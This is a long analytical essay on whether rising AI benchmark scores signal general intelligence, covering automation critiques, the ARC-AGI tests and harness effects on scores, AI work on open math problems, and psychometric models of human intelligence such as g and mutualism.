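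The figure comes from a real workplace, with the colleagues and half-explained requests that the tests leave out. It also concerns research, which might be the work that matters most because better research could produce better AI.

### The case that this is only automation

Many critics of AI hold some form of the view that all of these scores could rise to 100% without general intelligence coming any closer. In their account, developers choose a kind of work people already know how to do. They pay experts for examples, or build practice environments with answers a computer can check, and train a model on them. Once the model gets good at that work, the developers move on to the next kind. The list of automated tasks grows, but people did the part that required general intelligence when they worked out what each task was and what a good answer looks like.

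There is a good deal of evidence that companies work this way. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a supply chain of firms that build environments in which models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this to the expert systems of the 1980s, for which companies paid specialists to write down their reasoning as rules. Now they pay doctors and scientists for examples instead. Tamindir reports that the 14 companies that supplied the tasks for GDPx also sell training data to AI developers.

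Patel argues that if models were about to learn like people, all this preparation would be a waste of money, since a new employee doesn't need to rehearse with every program the office might use. He describes a biologist who said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel thinks the reply misses the point, because the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist does many other small tasks that nobody has built a training set for. In his view, people are valuable because they don't need a training set for each task.

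Robin Hanson has long seen AI as the latest stage in centuries of automation. In *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* (2016), he compared the machine learning of the time to an invention that might be impressive but improves only the largest pipes, when most of the value of pipes is in the small ones. He expected the new methods to help mainly where a company had a huge amount of suitable data, and thought most business problems needed only simple statistics.

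Erik Larson, a computer scientist and author, argues in Mind Matters' *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance* that all automation is narrow in principle, because engineers can automate a problem only by translating it into a form a computer can handle and specifying the steps for working on it. Language models cover more subjects than a chess program does, but in his view they have only one narrow skill, predicting text.

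### The first-step fallacy

If the critics are right, even a correct count of automated tasks should not be extrapolated. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI from the 1960s on, called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus argued that solving a limited problem early on is no reason to expect to solve the whole problem, because a serious obstacle may lie between the two. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

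Climbing the tree did bring the monkey closer to the moon, and with a precise enough measurement we could calculate the fraction of the distance it covered. That fraction would be useless for predicting a moon landing, because climbing higher doesn't lead to a rocket.

The first of four common errors that Melanie Mitchell describes in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) is to assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. People who assume this greet each success, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, as a step toward general intelligence. She thinks common sense has repeatedly been the obstacle between the two. Another error on her list is to assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines. A list of tasks weighted by wages or working hours is open to this objection, because nobody is paid for common-sense knowledge, such as knowing that a cup will fall if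 you let go of it.

Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, an essay from about 20 months after GPT-4's release, adds that the remaining obstacles are hard to see partly because the work that is easiest to test is also the easiest to train on. This is also true of METR's automatically scored tasks. In the essay's example, a robot wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics and swimming and seems about to win everything, until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent or played with a team.

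However, the fallacy is only a warning about a kind of inference, and some first steps do lead to the goal. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 lasted 12 seconds, and people who expected better versions of the same machine to fly longer were right. A critic who applies Dreyfus's warning to AI also has to explain why more training of the present kind won't work. Patel's explanation is that the models don't learn on the job, which can be tested.

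### Twenty years of American jobs

Hanson also looked for signs that the pattern of automation was changing. He and Keller Scholl published *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* in 2020, when many people expected AI to transform employment soon. They used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. The reports came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which also describes the features of each job.

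Scholl and Hanson asked which job features predicted a high level of automation. Pay, employment and published ratings of how vulnerable a job was to automation together explained about 15% of the variation. The 25 best O*NET features explained about 55%. The strongest of these was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, which is more typical of factory automation than of chatbots. The best predictors didn't change over the twenty years, and the average reported level of automation didn't change significantly. Jobs had become more suitable for automation, by enough to raise the expected level by about a third of a standard deviation. Increases in automation didn't predict changes in a job's pay or employment.

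So up to 2019, AI seemed to be part of ordinary automation, as Hanson had said. But Scholl and Hanson acknowledged that the measure could have missed a change if people's idea of a "highly automated" job became stricter over the years. The reported level could then stay flat while machines took over more of the work.

The study ended before GPT-3, and it is now mainly useful as a record of the old pattern. The work AI can do has changed a lot since then. Patwardhan and colleagues checked their measure of digital work against an older classification and found that digital jobs involve more non-routine thinking and less routine or manual work, which makes them nearly the opposite of jobs in which a machine sets the pace. The few freelance projects that AI completed in 2025 included sound effects for a video game, logos and written reports.

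In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied how AI's abilities spread from task to task. They collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET. They found broad, continuous improvement across tasks. They saw little sign of AI mastering one small group of tasks after another, which would make its performance jump suddenly on some tasks while staying the same on others.

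This is a problem for the simplest version of the automation argument, but perhaps not for Patel's, because companies that buy examples from hundreds of professions at once could also produce a broad improvement. The sample contains only tasks that a language model can attempt through text, so it can't show whether AI is improving as broadly at other work. These newer studies also measure what AI can do, while Scholl and Hanson measured how automated jobs actually were. Repeating their analysis with reports from after 2022 would show whether the old pattern has changed in workplaces too.

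### One method for many tasks

The most direct reply to the critics is that earlier automation was different. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of the electronic calculator, which took over the work of people who did sums for a living. When those people learned other jobs, the calculator couldn't do the new jobs too. A language model often can, because developers use much the same method to train one model for law, programming and logo design. Mazeika and colleagues expect that an AI that could do all present remote work, without having merely memorised it, could probably also do new jobs as they appear.

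Hanson's pipe analogy also fits less well now. Machine learning in 2016 needed a large dataset for each problem, so it helped mainly with the largest problems. Language models now help with very small pipes too, since a small business can ask one to sort its invoices without collecting any data. Larson's objection that the model is only predicting text describes how the model works, but doesn't establish what it can't do. In 2025 he cited the disappointing release of GPT-5 as a sign that the approach had reached its limits. That evidence now looks weak, because OpenAI's score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 1.7% to about 21% in the following year.

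Of the 240 projects in that index, 230 are private, so developers can't easily train on them. But they can buy thousands of similar projects from other freelancers. The main question here is whether the jump to 41.3% came from general improvement or from practice with very similar work, and we can't tell from the score alone. François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are an attempt to separate the two.

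### Automating the research itself

Another reply is that Patel is mostly right, but this doesn't matter much. Even if AI needs special training for every skill, AI trained to do AI research could help find a better way to learn.

An *AI 2027* co-author made this argument in response to Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. The co-author gave even odds by the end of 2028, because automated programming and then automated research would speed up the discovery of how to make AI learn this way. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also thought AI research would probably be fully automated before AI could learn as efficiently as the best people. He thought developers would make up for slow learning with huge amounts of practice.

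A comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* takes this further by considering a large group of AI agents that might need a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a job. If ten thousand copies collected data at once and shared it without loss, the group would still learn ten times as fast as one person. The comment acknowledges that this wouldn't work for everything, such as learning to win a war, because nobody can fight a thousand wars at once.

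Patel finds it very implausible that a machine without a child's ability to learn would discover how learning works, which people have been trying to do for most of a century. He also asks why companies would teach their models to make consultants' slides if they expected automated researchers soon. Companies also need customers in the meantime, which weakens the second point. Anthropic's 26% and METR's finding that its progress has nearly doubled in speed give the reply some support, though a model could speed up present methods a great deal without finding the missing one.

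For some purposes, the disagreement about intelligence may not matter. An accountant who loses her job to a system trained on a million tax returns has lost it whether or not the system understands tax law the way she does. Under OpenAI's economic definition, automating enough tasks would count as achieving AGI.

### When every success becomes automation

Critics of AI tend to think a task requires intelligence until a machine does it, and then to see it as mere calculation. This tendency, called the AI effect, can make their argument impossible to refute. The AI historian Pamela McCorduck described how, whenever someone got a computer to do something such as play good checkers, critics answered that this wasn't really thinking.

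Larson's argument comes close to treating every problem that engineers automate as narrow because they automated it. By that standard, no achievement could show that AI had become general.

Patel admits to moving the goalposts but thinks this is partly justified. He says that if he had seen Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work. It couldn't, and he concludes that he had underestimated how much a job involves. This is a reasonable way to learn from a failed prediction. It becomes a problem if the list of missing abilities grows every time AI acquires one, and he expects to be naming more missing abilities in 2030.

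He avoids the trap by holding AI to one fixed standard, the ability to do 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. He also uses revenue as a test, reasoning that businesses would pay trillions of dollars a year for AI that could replace their staff. He put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below that level, though three seems closer, since OpenAI alone was earning about $20 billion a year by then. The test is still useful because AI can fail it.

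### Findings that would count against each side

Patel's own example, if it came true, would be strong evidence against the view that this is only automation. He imagines hiring an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would. The developers couldn't have trained it on his channel beforehand, so it would have to learn from the same comments and corrections that a person gets. One such editor might be a special case, but if the same system also learned a dozen unrelated jobs this way, it would be hard to call each a separate piece of automation.

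A cheaper test would be to find out which professions AI companies have bought examples from, and compare AI's progress in those professions with its progress in the rest. If AI improved just as fast in the rest, the training would be producing something more general than a list of skills.

The opposite result would count against the view that each new task is progress toward general intelligence. Suppose the best models reached 90% on the Remote Labor Index, fell back to 5% when its makers replaced the projects with unfamiliar kinds of work, and recovered only after developers had bought new examples. B would then have risen almost to its maximum on one list while changing little on the next.

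The claim about automated research needs a different test, because its supporters already expect models to learn inefficiently for a while. If AI led nearly all the research at the largest companies for several years and models still needed a new set of examples for every job, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

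## Whether AI can learn tasks it was not prepared for

A rising score on the Remote Labor Index could come from practice on similar work. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that every score for skill has this problem, because developers can raise a system's skill at a task as much as they like by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data.

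One of his examples is a simple lookup table that stores situations from a video game along with a good move for each. In a new situation, it plays the move stored for the most similar one. It barely generalises, but with unlimited data it could master any video game, because almost every situation would be close to one it had stored. OpenAI Five, a more sophisticated system, trained on 45,000 years of play of the strategy game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days after it opened to the public, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

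We take chess skill as a sign of intelligence in people because nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must be good at learning. The inference fails for a machine that got its skill some other way. Chollet uses this point to defend critics accused of the AI effect. In his view, the intelligence that goes into making a chess program belongs to the programmers, and the finished program is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof on it.

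Chollet also distinguishes cognitive automation from cognitive autonomy. An automated system applies what people have already worked out or demonstrated, while an autonomous one can deal by itself with situations its makers didn't foresee.

### Skill for a given amount of preparation

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains from what it already knows and what it experiences. Without the probabilities and weights in the full version, his formula is:

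$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts the task. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while practising, so repeating a lesson it has already learned adds nothing. Generalisation difficulty is how much the simplest program that solves the practice examples would have to change to solve the test. If the test only repeats the practice, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score, however well the system does.

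Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first starts with priors of 0.1 and needs 0.3 of experience, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5 on Chollet's measure. The second starts with priors of 0.5 and needs 0.7 of experience, so it scores 0.6/(0.5 + 0.7) = 0.5. The two would get equal scores on an ordinary test, but the first is three times as intelligent by Chollet's measure.

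Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system. Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find that length. The result also depends on which tasks someone includes and how much they value each one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence is just skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could use to build better tests, and didn't claim that his was the only true one.

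### A test made of small puzzles

Chollet designed his own test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to hold priors and experience roughly equal for people and machines. The puzzles rely only on knowledge people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and how to handle small numbers and simple shapes. They contain no words or learned symbols. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples of it, so there is little to practise on.

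Here is an invented puzzle in the same style, on a five-by-five grid. In the first example, a red square is at the left end of the second row and a grey wall fills the right-hand column. In the solution, the square has moved along its row until it touches the wall. In the second example, the red square is at the right end of the fourth row and the wall fills the left-hand column. The square has again moved along its row to the wall in the solution. The test grid has a red square in the middle of the top row and a wall along the bottom.

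Most people would move the red square down until it rests on the wall. A program that had learned to slide squares sideways would fail, even though that rule fits both examples. Changing "sideways" to "toward the wall" is a small example of what Chollet calls generalisation difficulty.

Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and people solve one from version 1 in about 30 seconds. Most AI approaches scored below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the tests. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes the later gains to systems that reason or adapt while working on a puzzle, and says language models without such reasoning still do badly. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests and is usually called ARC Prize.

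Version 2, from March 2025, kept the grids but used rules that combine several steps. People need about five minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize had more than 400 untrained people try the puzzles to make sure that people could solve each one.

### From puzzles to games

Version 3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys and sometimes click, but nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program that solved two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

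Only 25 games are public. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private. It made the private games harder, and their rules overlap little with those of the public games. It uses 55 of the private games for the official scores of commercial models and the other 55 for its competition.

The score compares the number of moves an AI makes with the number people needed on their first try. If people needed h moves to complete a level and the AI needed a, then:

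$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

ARC Prize squares the ratio of human moves to AI moves, so an AI that needs twice as many moves as people gets 25% instead of 50%. The squaring is meant to penalise systems that try everything until something works. That approach had won a preview competition in 2025, where the top entry scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned which moves changed the screen. A cap prevents one lucky shortcut from inflating the total, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, an agent that matches people on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 20%, because those levels carry 3 of the 15 available points.

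*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that models lose no points for thinking. A model can compute for hours before each move.

### What 100% means

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the test if at least two of them finished it, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every game. The h in the formula is roughly the median number of moves among people who completed the level, so people who gave up don't affect it.

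The average person therefore scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester scored 48%. An AI that scores 38.3% on the same games has covered 38.3% of the distance if C is a perfect score, and about 80% if C is the average tester's score.

ARC Prize has also changed the human baseline, h. At launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, h came from the second-best of the ten players, a stricter standard than the median. Claude Opus 4.6's score was 0.25% at launch and is 0.50% in the revised paper. The easier baseline may explain that increase, but something else must have changed too, because GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%.

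### Two tests that filled up

The table shows how scores have risen. OpenAI published the 95.0% in its own table.

| Date | System | Version 2 | Version 3, private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Leading models | 3.0% | – |
| February 2026 | Leading model | 84.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
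| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |

In early 2026, AI scored about 85% on version 2 of the ARC-AGI test and less than 1% on version 3. ARC Prize, which designed both versions, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Neither score measures how much of the distance to that goal AI has covered. ARC Prize says the series measures the "residual gap" between AI and people. It calls this gap a moving target, so it makes a new test when models master the old one.

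### Why Astra has two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. In these games, it sends the model each new screen, passes the model's move back to the game, and determines how much of the model's earlier moves and reasoning remains in its input.

In July, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and short notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI ran the model with two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of dropping it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

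The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's official 30.2%. But official scores come from the private games, which are harder, so the comparison doesn't show which model was better.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the private games with both arrangements (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and Astra scored 62.7% with it at the highest reasoning setting. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations, much as OpenAI's two settings do. Astra's best score with it was 99.9%, and that run cost less.

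Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% using the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. It also warns against a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because those scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

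The 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same simple setup. For comparing Astra with people, the 99.9% seems fairer, because human players could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier and the adapter gives the model no information about the games. Chollet similarly said, in a statement added to The Decoder's article, that general settings available to every customer are acceptable but harnesses made for the test are not. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to pass with the Standard harness.

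A good reason to ban purpose-built harnesses is that their gains may not carry over to other games. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, but on another game it scored 0% either way. The researchers had built their strategy around a few public games. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, says that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its product, but that figure should carry little weight without a test on games the developers haven't seen. ARC Prize itself released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

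### Adaptation or preparation

Astra's official results are hard to explain as memorisation. The games were private, and with the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing far more exploration than people even after it could finish the games. It now finds that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it has worked out a game's rules.

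ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and meaningful progress toward generalisation, but it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it had warned at launch that full marks wouldn't prove AGI. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model also learns new environments more efficiently. Chollet, one of the reviewers of ARC Prize's analysis, had said in the spring that any rapid improvement on version 3 would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores rose from under 1% to at least 62.7% in less than six months, so the progress is real by that standard.

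A sceptic can answer that developers trained the skill into the models. ARC Prize believes this happened with versions 1 and 2. A model can generate puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check its answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The private puzzles then differ only slightly from ones the model has practised. As evidence, ARC Prize cites a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of plain numbers and correctly named the colours they stand for in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much of its score came from practice.

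For version 3, the best evidence concerns Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited the model's lead to stronger logical reasoning. But when Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzle games, it improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on version 3, and it statistically tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

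Witness is one person's test, but it is the right kind of check, because a general ability to learn new games should carry over to a different set of games. Practice probably explains at least some of Opus 5's gain. It is unclear whether the same is true of Astra. OpenAI also had time to train Astra on similar games, but that isn't evidence that it did.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled without further training when OpenAI changed how much the model could remember. Practice therefore can't explain every difference in scores, and some of the low scores in the spring and summer came from the way the test handled memory.

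Researchers also disagree about which ability was holding models back. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that models could see the games well enough, because the same models succeeded once people gave them the right strategy. But according to the subtitle of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, perception and not planning governs performance on the test. Models receive the screen as a grid of numbers, while people see shapes and colours. A harness built by hand might do some of the seeing as well as the planning, so its success doesn't show which ability the models lacked. If perception was a large part of the problem, the rise from 0.5% measures something narrower than learning.

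Computation is another possible explanation. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. This difference doesn't count against Astra under Chollet's formula, which includes information but not computing power. An employer would care more about it, because a system that learns as quickly as a person but costs 27 times as much isn't yet a replacement for one.

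The bigger problem is that the version 3 score covers only part of Chollet's formula. Counting moves measures the experience a player needs inside a game but not the player's priors, which for a language model include most of what people have written and perhaps many practice games. ARC Prize tries to make those priors useless by inventing unfamiliar games, but nobody has measured how well this works. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a test like his shouldn't be used on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. Astra needs fewer moves per game than people do, but nobody knows whether it has also passed them in skill-acquisition efficiency.

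The games are also short: people who finished one usually took about eight minutes, and the rules never changed while they played. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomes the symbolic notes as a kind of world model he has long argued for, but says the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended work in the real world. ARC Prize similarly says the games don't represent the real world's complexity. A model could score high on them and still be unable to learn a job over six months, which is Patel's complaint, because a player doesn't have to carry what it learned in one game into the next.

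### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved math problems are another way to test whether AI can do tasks it wasn't prepared for, since no developer can have trained a model on a solution that doesn't exist. OpenAI says in passing that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The decades-old conjecture is that if a network stays connected no matter which single link is cut, it has a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice. But the same model scored 7.8% on games that untrained people can finish in minutes.

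Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 of the hundreds of open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. AI solved two of the 68, or about 3%, on a fixed budget. This result is more informative than an isolated success because the fixed list and budget mean that failures are counted too.

However, the 3% doesn't mean that AI is 3% of the way to human level. Most adults, and most mathematicians, would solve none of these problems in a reasonable time. If C is the typical educated adult, AI is already past it. If C is everything that mathematicians will ever prove, nobody knows how far away it is. A bigger budget could also raise the percentage quickly, without any new ability.

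In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and that nobody had already proved the result in an overlooked paper.

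We also can't calculate a success rate from the number 722 without knowing how many problems the model tried. The rate would be about 90% if it had tried 800 and under 1% if it had tried 100,000. Most of the results could be valuable in either case.

A correct proof of an open problem is strong evidence that a model can produce something that wasn't in its training data, but weaker evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar subject. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper names knowledge of the field and reliable feedback as the conditions under which today's reasoning models do well, and mathematics provides both, with its huge written literature and exact ways to check an answer. In Chollet's terms, an open problem can have a high generalisation difficulty, but the model starts with enormous priors. A more demanding test would give a model a new branch of mathematics, with definitions that appear in no book,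 and compare how many worked examples the model and a good student each need.

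## What is and is not agreed about how human intelligence works

Chollet wrote his own definition of intelligence because psychologists had never agreed on one. Some critics go further and say that nobody can tell how close a machine is to human intelligence without a theory of human intelligence. But "a theory of intelligence" can mean a definition, which specifies what counts as intelligence; a map, which lists people's mental abilities and how they are related; or an explanation of the mechanism by which a brain produces those abilities.

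Physiologists can define digestion (breaking food down into substances the body can absorb), list the organs involved and explain how acid and enzymes digest food. Researchers who study intelligence have many overlapping definitions of it, a useful but disputed map of its parts, and explanations of only some of those parts.

### About seventy definitions

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published fourteen psychologists' very different views on what intelligence is. Lewis Terman, who had developed the Stanford-Binet intelligence test, defined it as the ability to carry on abstract thinking. Herbert Woodrow called it the capacity to acquire capacity. V. A. C. Henmon included the knowledge a person already has. In 1986 Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman put the question to about two dozen experts and again got a wide range of answers. Experts in both years often mentioned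 reasoning, problem solving and adapting to one's surroundings. The later group said more about culture and about how people monitor their own thinking.

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy definitions, 18 from AI researchers and the rest from psychologists, dictionaries and organisations. Legg and Hutter think many of these mean the same thing in different words. They used the most common features to build their own definition of intelligence, which is how well an agent can achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg later co-founded DeepMind and helped develop its ten-faculty framework.

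Legg and Hutter wrote in another article from the same year that "nobody really knows what intelligence is", as quoted in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The two views are compatible, since people can roughly agree on what counts as intelligence without knowing what produces it.

The remaining disagreements affect how a machine scores. GPT-5 has vast knowledge but keeps nothing it learns from its users, so it does much better under Henmon's definition than under Woodrow's. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring proposed that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. His definition avoids the argument but doesn't help us decide which tests to give a machine.

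### How factor analysis produces a map

Psychologists have drawn their maps of mental ability mostly from correlations between test scores. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Suppose several hundred people take four tests, with these results:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Block puzzles | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
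| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Block puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, so people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The table also has a simpler structure than its six different correlations suggest. Give vocabulary the number 0.8, arithmetic 0.7, block puzzles 0.6 and digit memory 0.5, and each correlation is the product of two of these numbers. For example, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Psychologists call the numbers loadings, and they can work them out from the correlations:

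$$\lambda_{\text{vocabulary}}^2 = \frac{0.56 \times 0.48}{0.42} = 0.64, \qquad \lambda_{\text{vocabulary}} = 0.8$$

A single hidden quantity, or factor, can therefore account for all the correlations. It accounts for 64% of the variance (a measure of how much people's scores differ) in vocabulary, and an average of about 44% across all four tests.

Charles Spearman found this pattern in real test scores in 1904 and called the factor g, for general intelligence. The pattern has held up extremely well. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50 and say that g accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences in scores. Researchers have also found a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer.

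Similar tests correlate more strongly than they would if g were the only factor. Two vocabulary tests, for instance, correlate more strongly with each other than with a puzzle test. Psychologists therefore add a factor for each group of similar tests, and these factors became the broad abilities of CHC theory, the classification the AGI score is based on.

### Differences between people

Factor analysis works only on differences between people. Nearly everyone has two legs, so the number of legs explains almost none of the differences in how fast people run, even though legs are essential for running. Similarly, a mental process that works equally well in everyone wouldn't show up as a factor, however much thinking depended on it.

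Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that why people differ in ability and how the mind works are largely independent questions. We learn very little about how anyone chooses a chess move from knowing that practice explains why some people play better than others. Someone could also know exactly how people do arithmetic without knowing why some are better at it. Finding one general factor in people's scores therefore doesn't mean that the brain has a general intelligence module.

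Many psychologists nevertheless treat g as something inside each person. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes this common interpretation, in which a factor calculated across people is taken to be a general ability that causes each person's performance. That may be right, but it needs evidence beyond the correlations.

The reliance on differences between people also affects which abilities the map includes. Test designers usually drop questions that everybody answers correctly, because such questions can't distinguish one person from another. A map based on the remaining questions gives little space to what all healthy adults can do, such as recognising their own kitchen from a new angle. Machines can fail at these things. The map was never meant to be a full list of what a mind needs, though it does include at least one ability of this kind, the storage of new memories,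 where GPT-5 scored zero.

### Three explanations of the same correlations

The oldest explanation for the correlations is that they have one common cause. Van der Maas and colleagues compare this to mediocre thermometers, whose readings agree because they all respond to the temperature. Spearman thought the cause might be a kind of mental energy, and others have suggested mental speed. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* reports that most researchers accept g as a description of the scores but still debate what it is.

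Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. In their account, each test uses several mental processes, and scores correlate because different tests use some of the same ones. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* stresses that no single process is necessary for every question on every test, so there is no general ability. The four tests could work like this:

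| Test | Processes it uses |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | A, B, C |
| Arithmetic | A, D, E |
| Block puzzles | B, D, F |
| Digit memory | C, E, F |

Any two tests share exactly one of their three processes. If the processes are unrelated and all count equally, every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.33. Factor analysis then finds a single factor, with a loading of 0.58 for each test, that reproduces the correlations perfectly, even though no process is involved in more than two of the tests.

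This example leaves out an important part of Kovacs and Conway's theory. Some of the shared processes are general, such as controlling attention, while others are specific to an area such as language. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, other processes in the same area can make up for a weak specific process, but nothing can make up for a weak general one. If that is true, neither an ordinary average nor Fourati's stricter formula describes how human abilities combine, because how much a strength can compensate depends on which process is weak.

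Mutualism, which van der Maas and colleagues support, explains the correlations by how abilities develop. A child with a good vocabulary learns more from explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out the meaning of new words. The researchers adapted an equation that ecologists use for species that help each other grow:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

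Here x is the level of an ability, a is its growth rate, and K is the limit it would reach alone, which depends on genes and environment. M is how much one ability helps another. When growth stops, each ability has reached:

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

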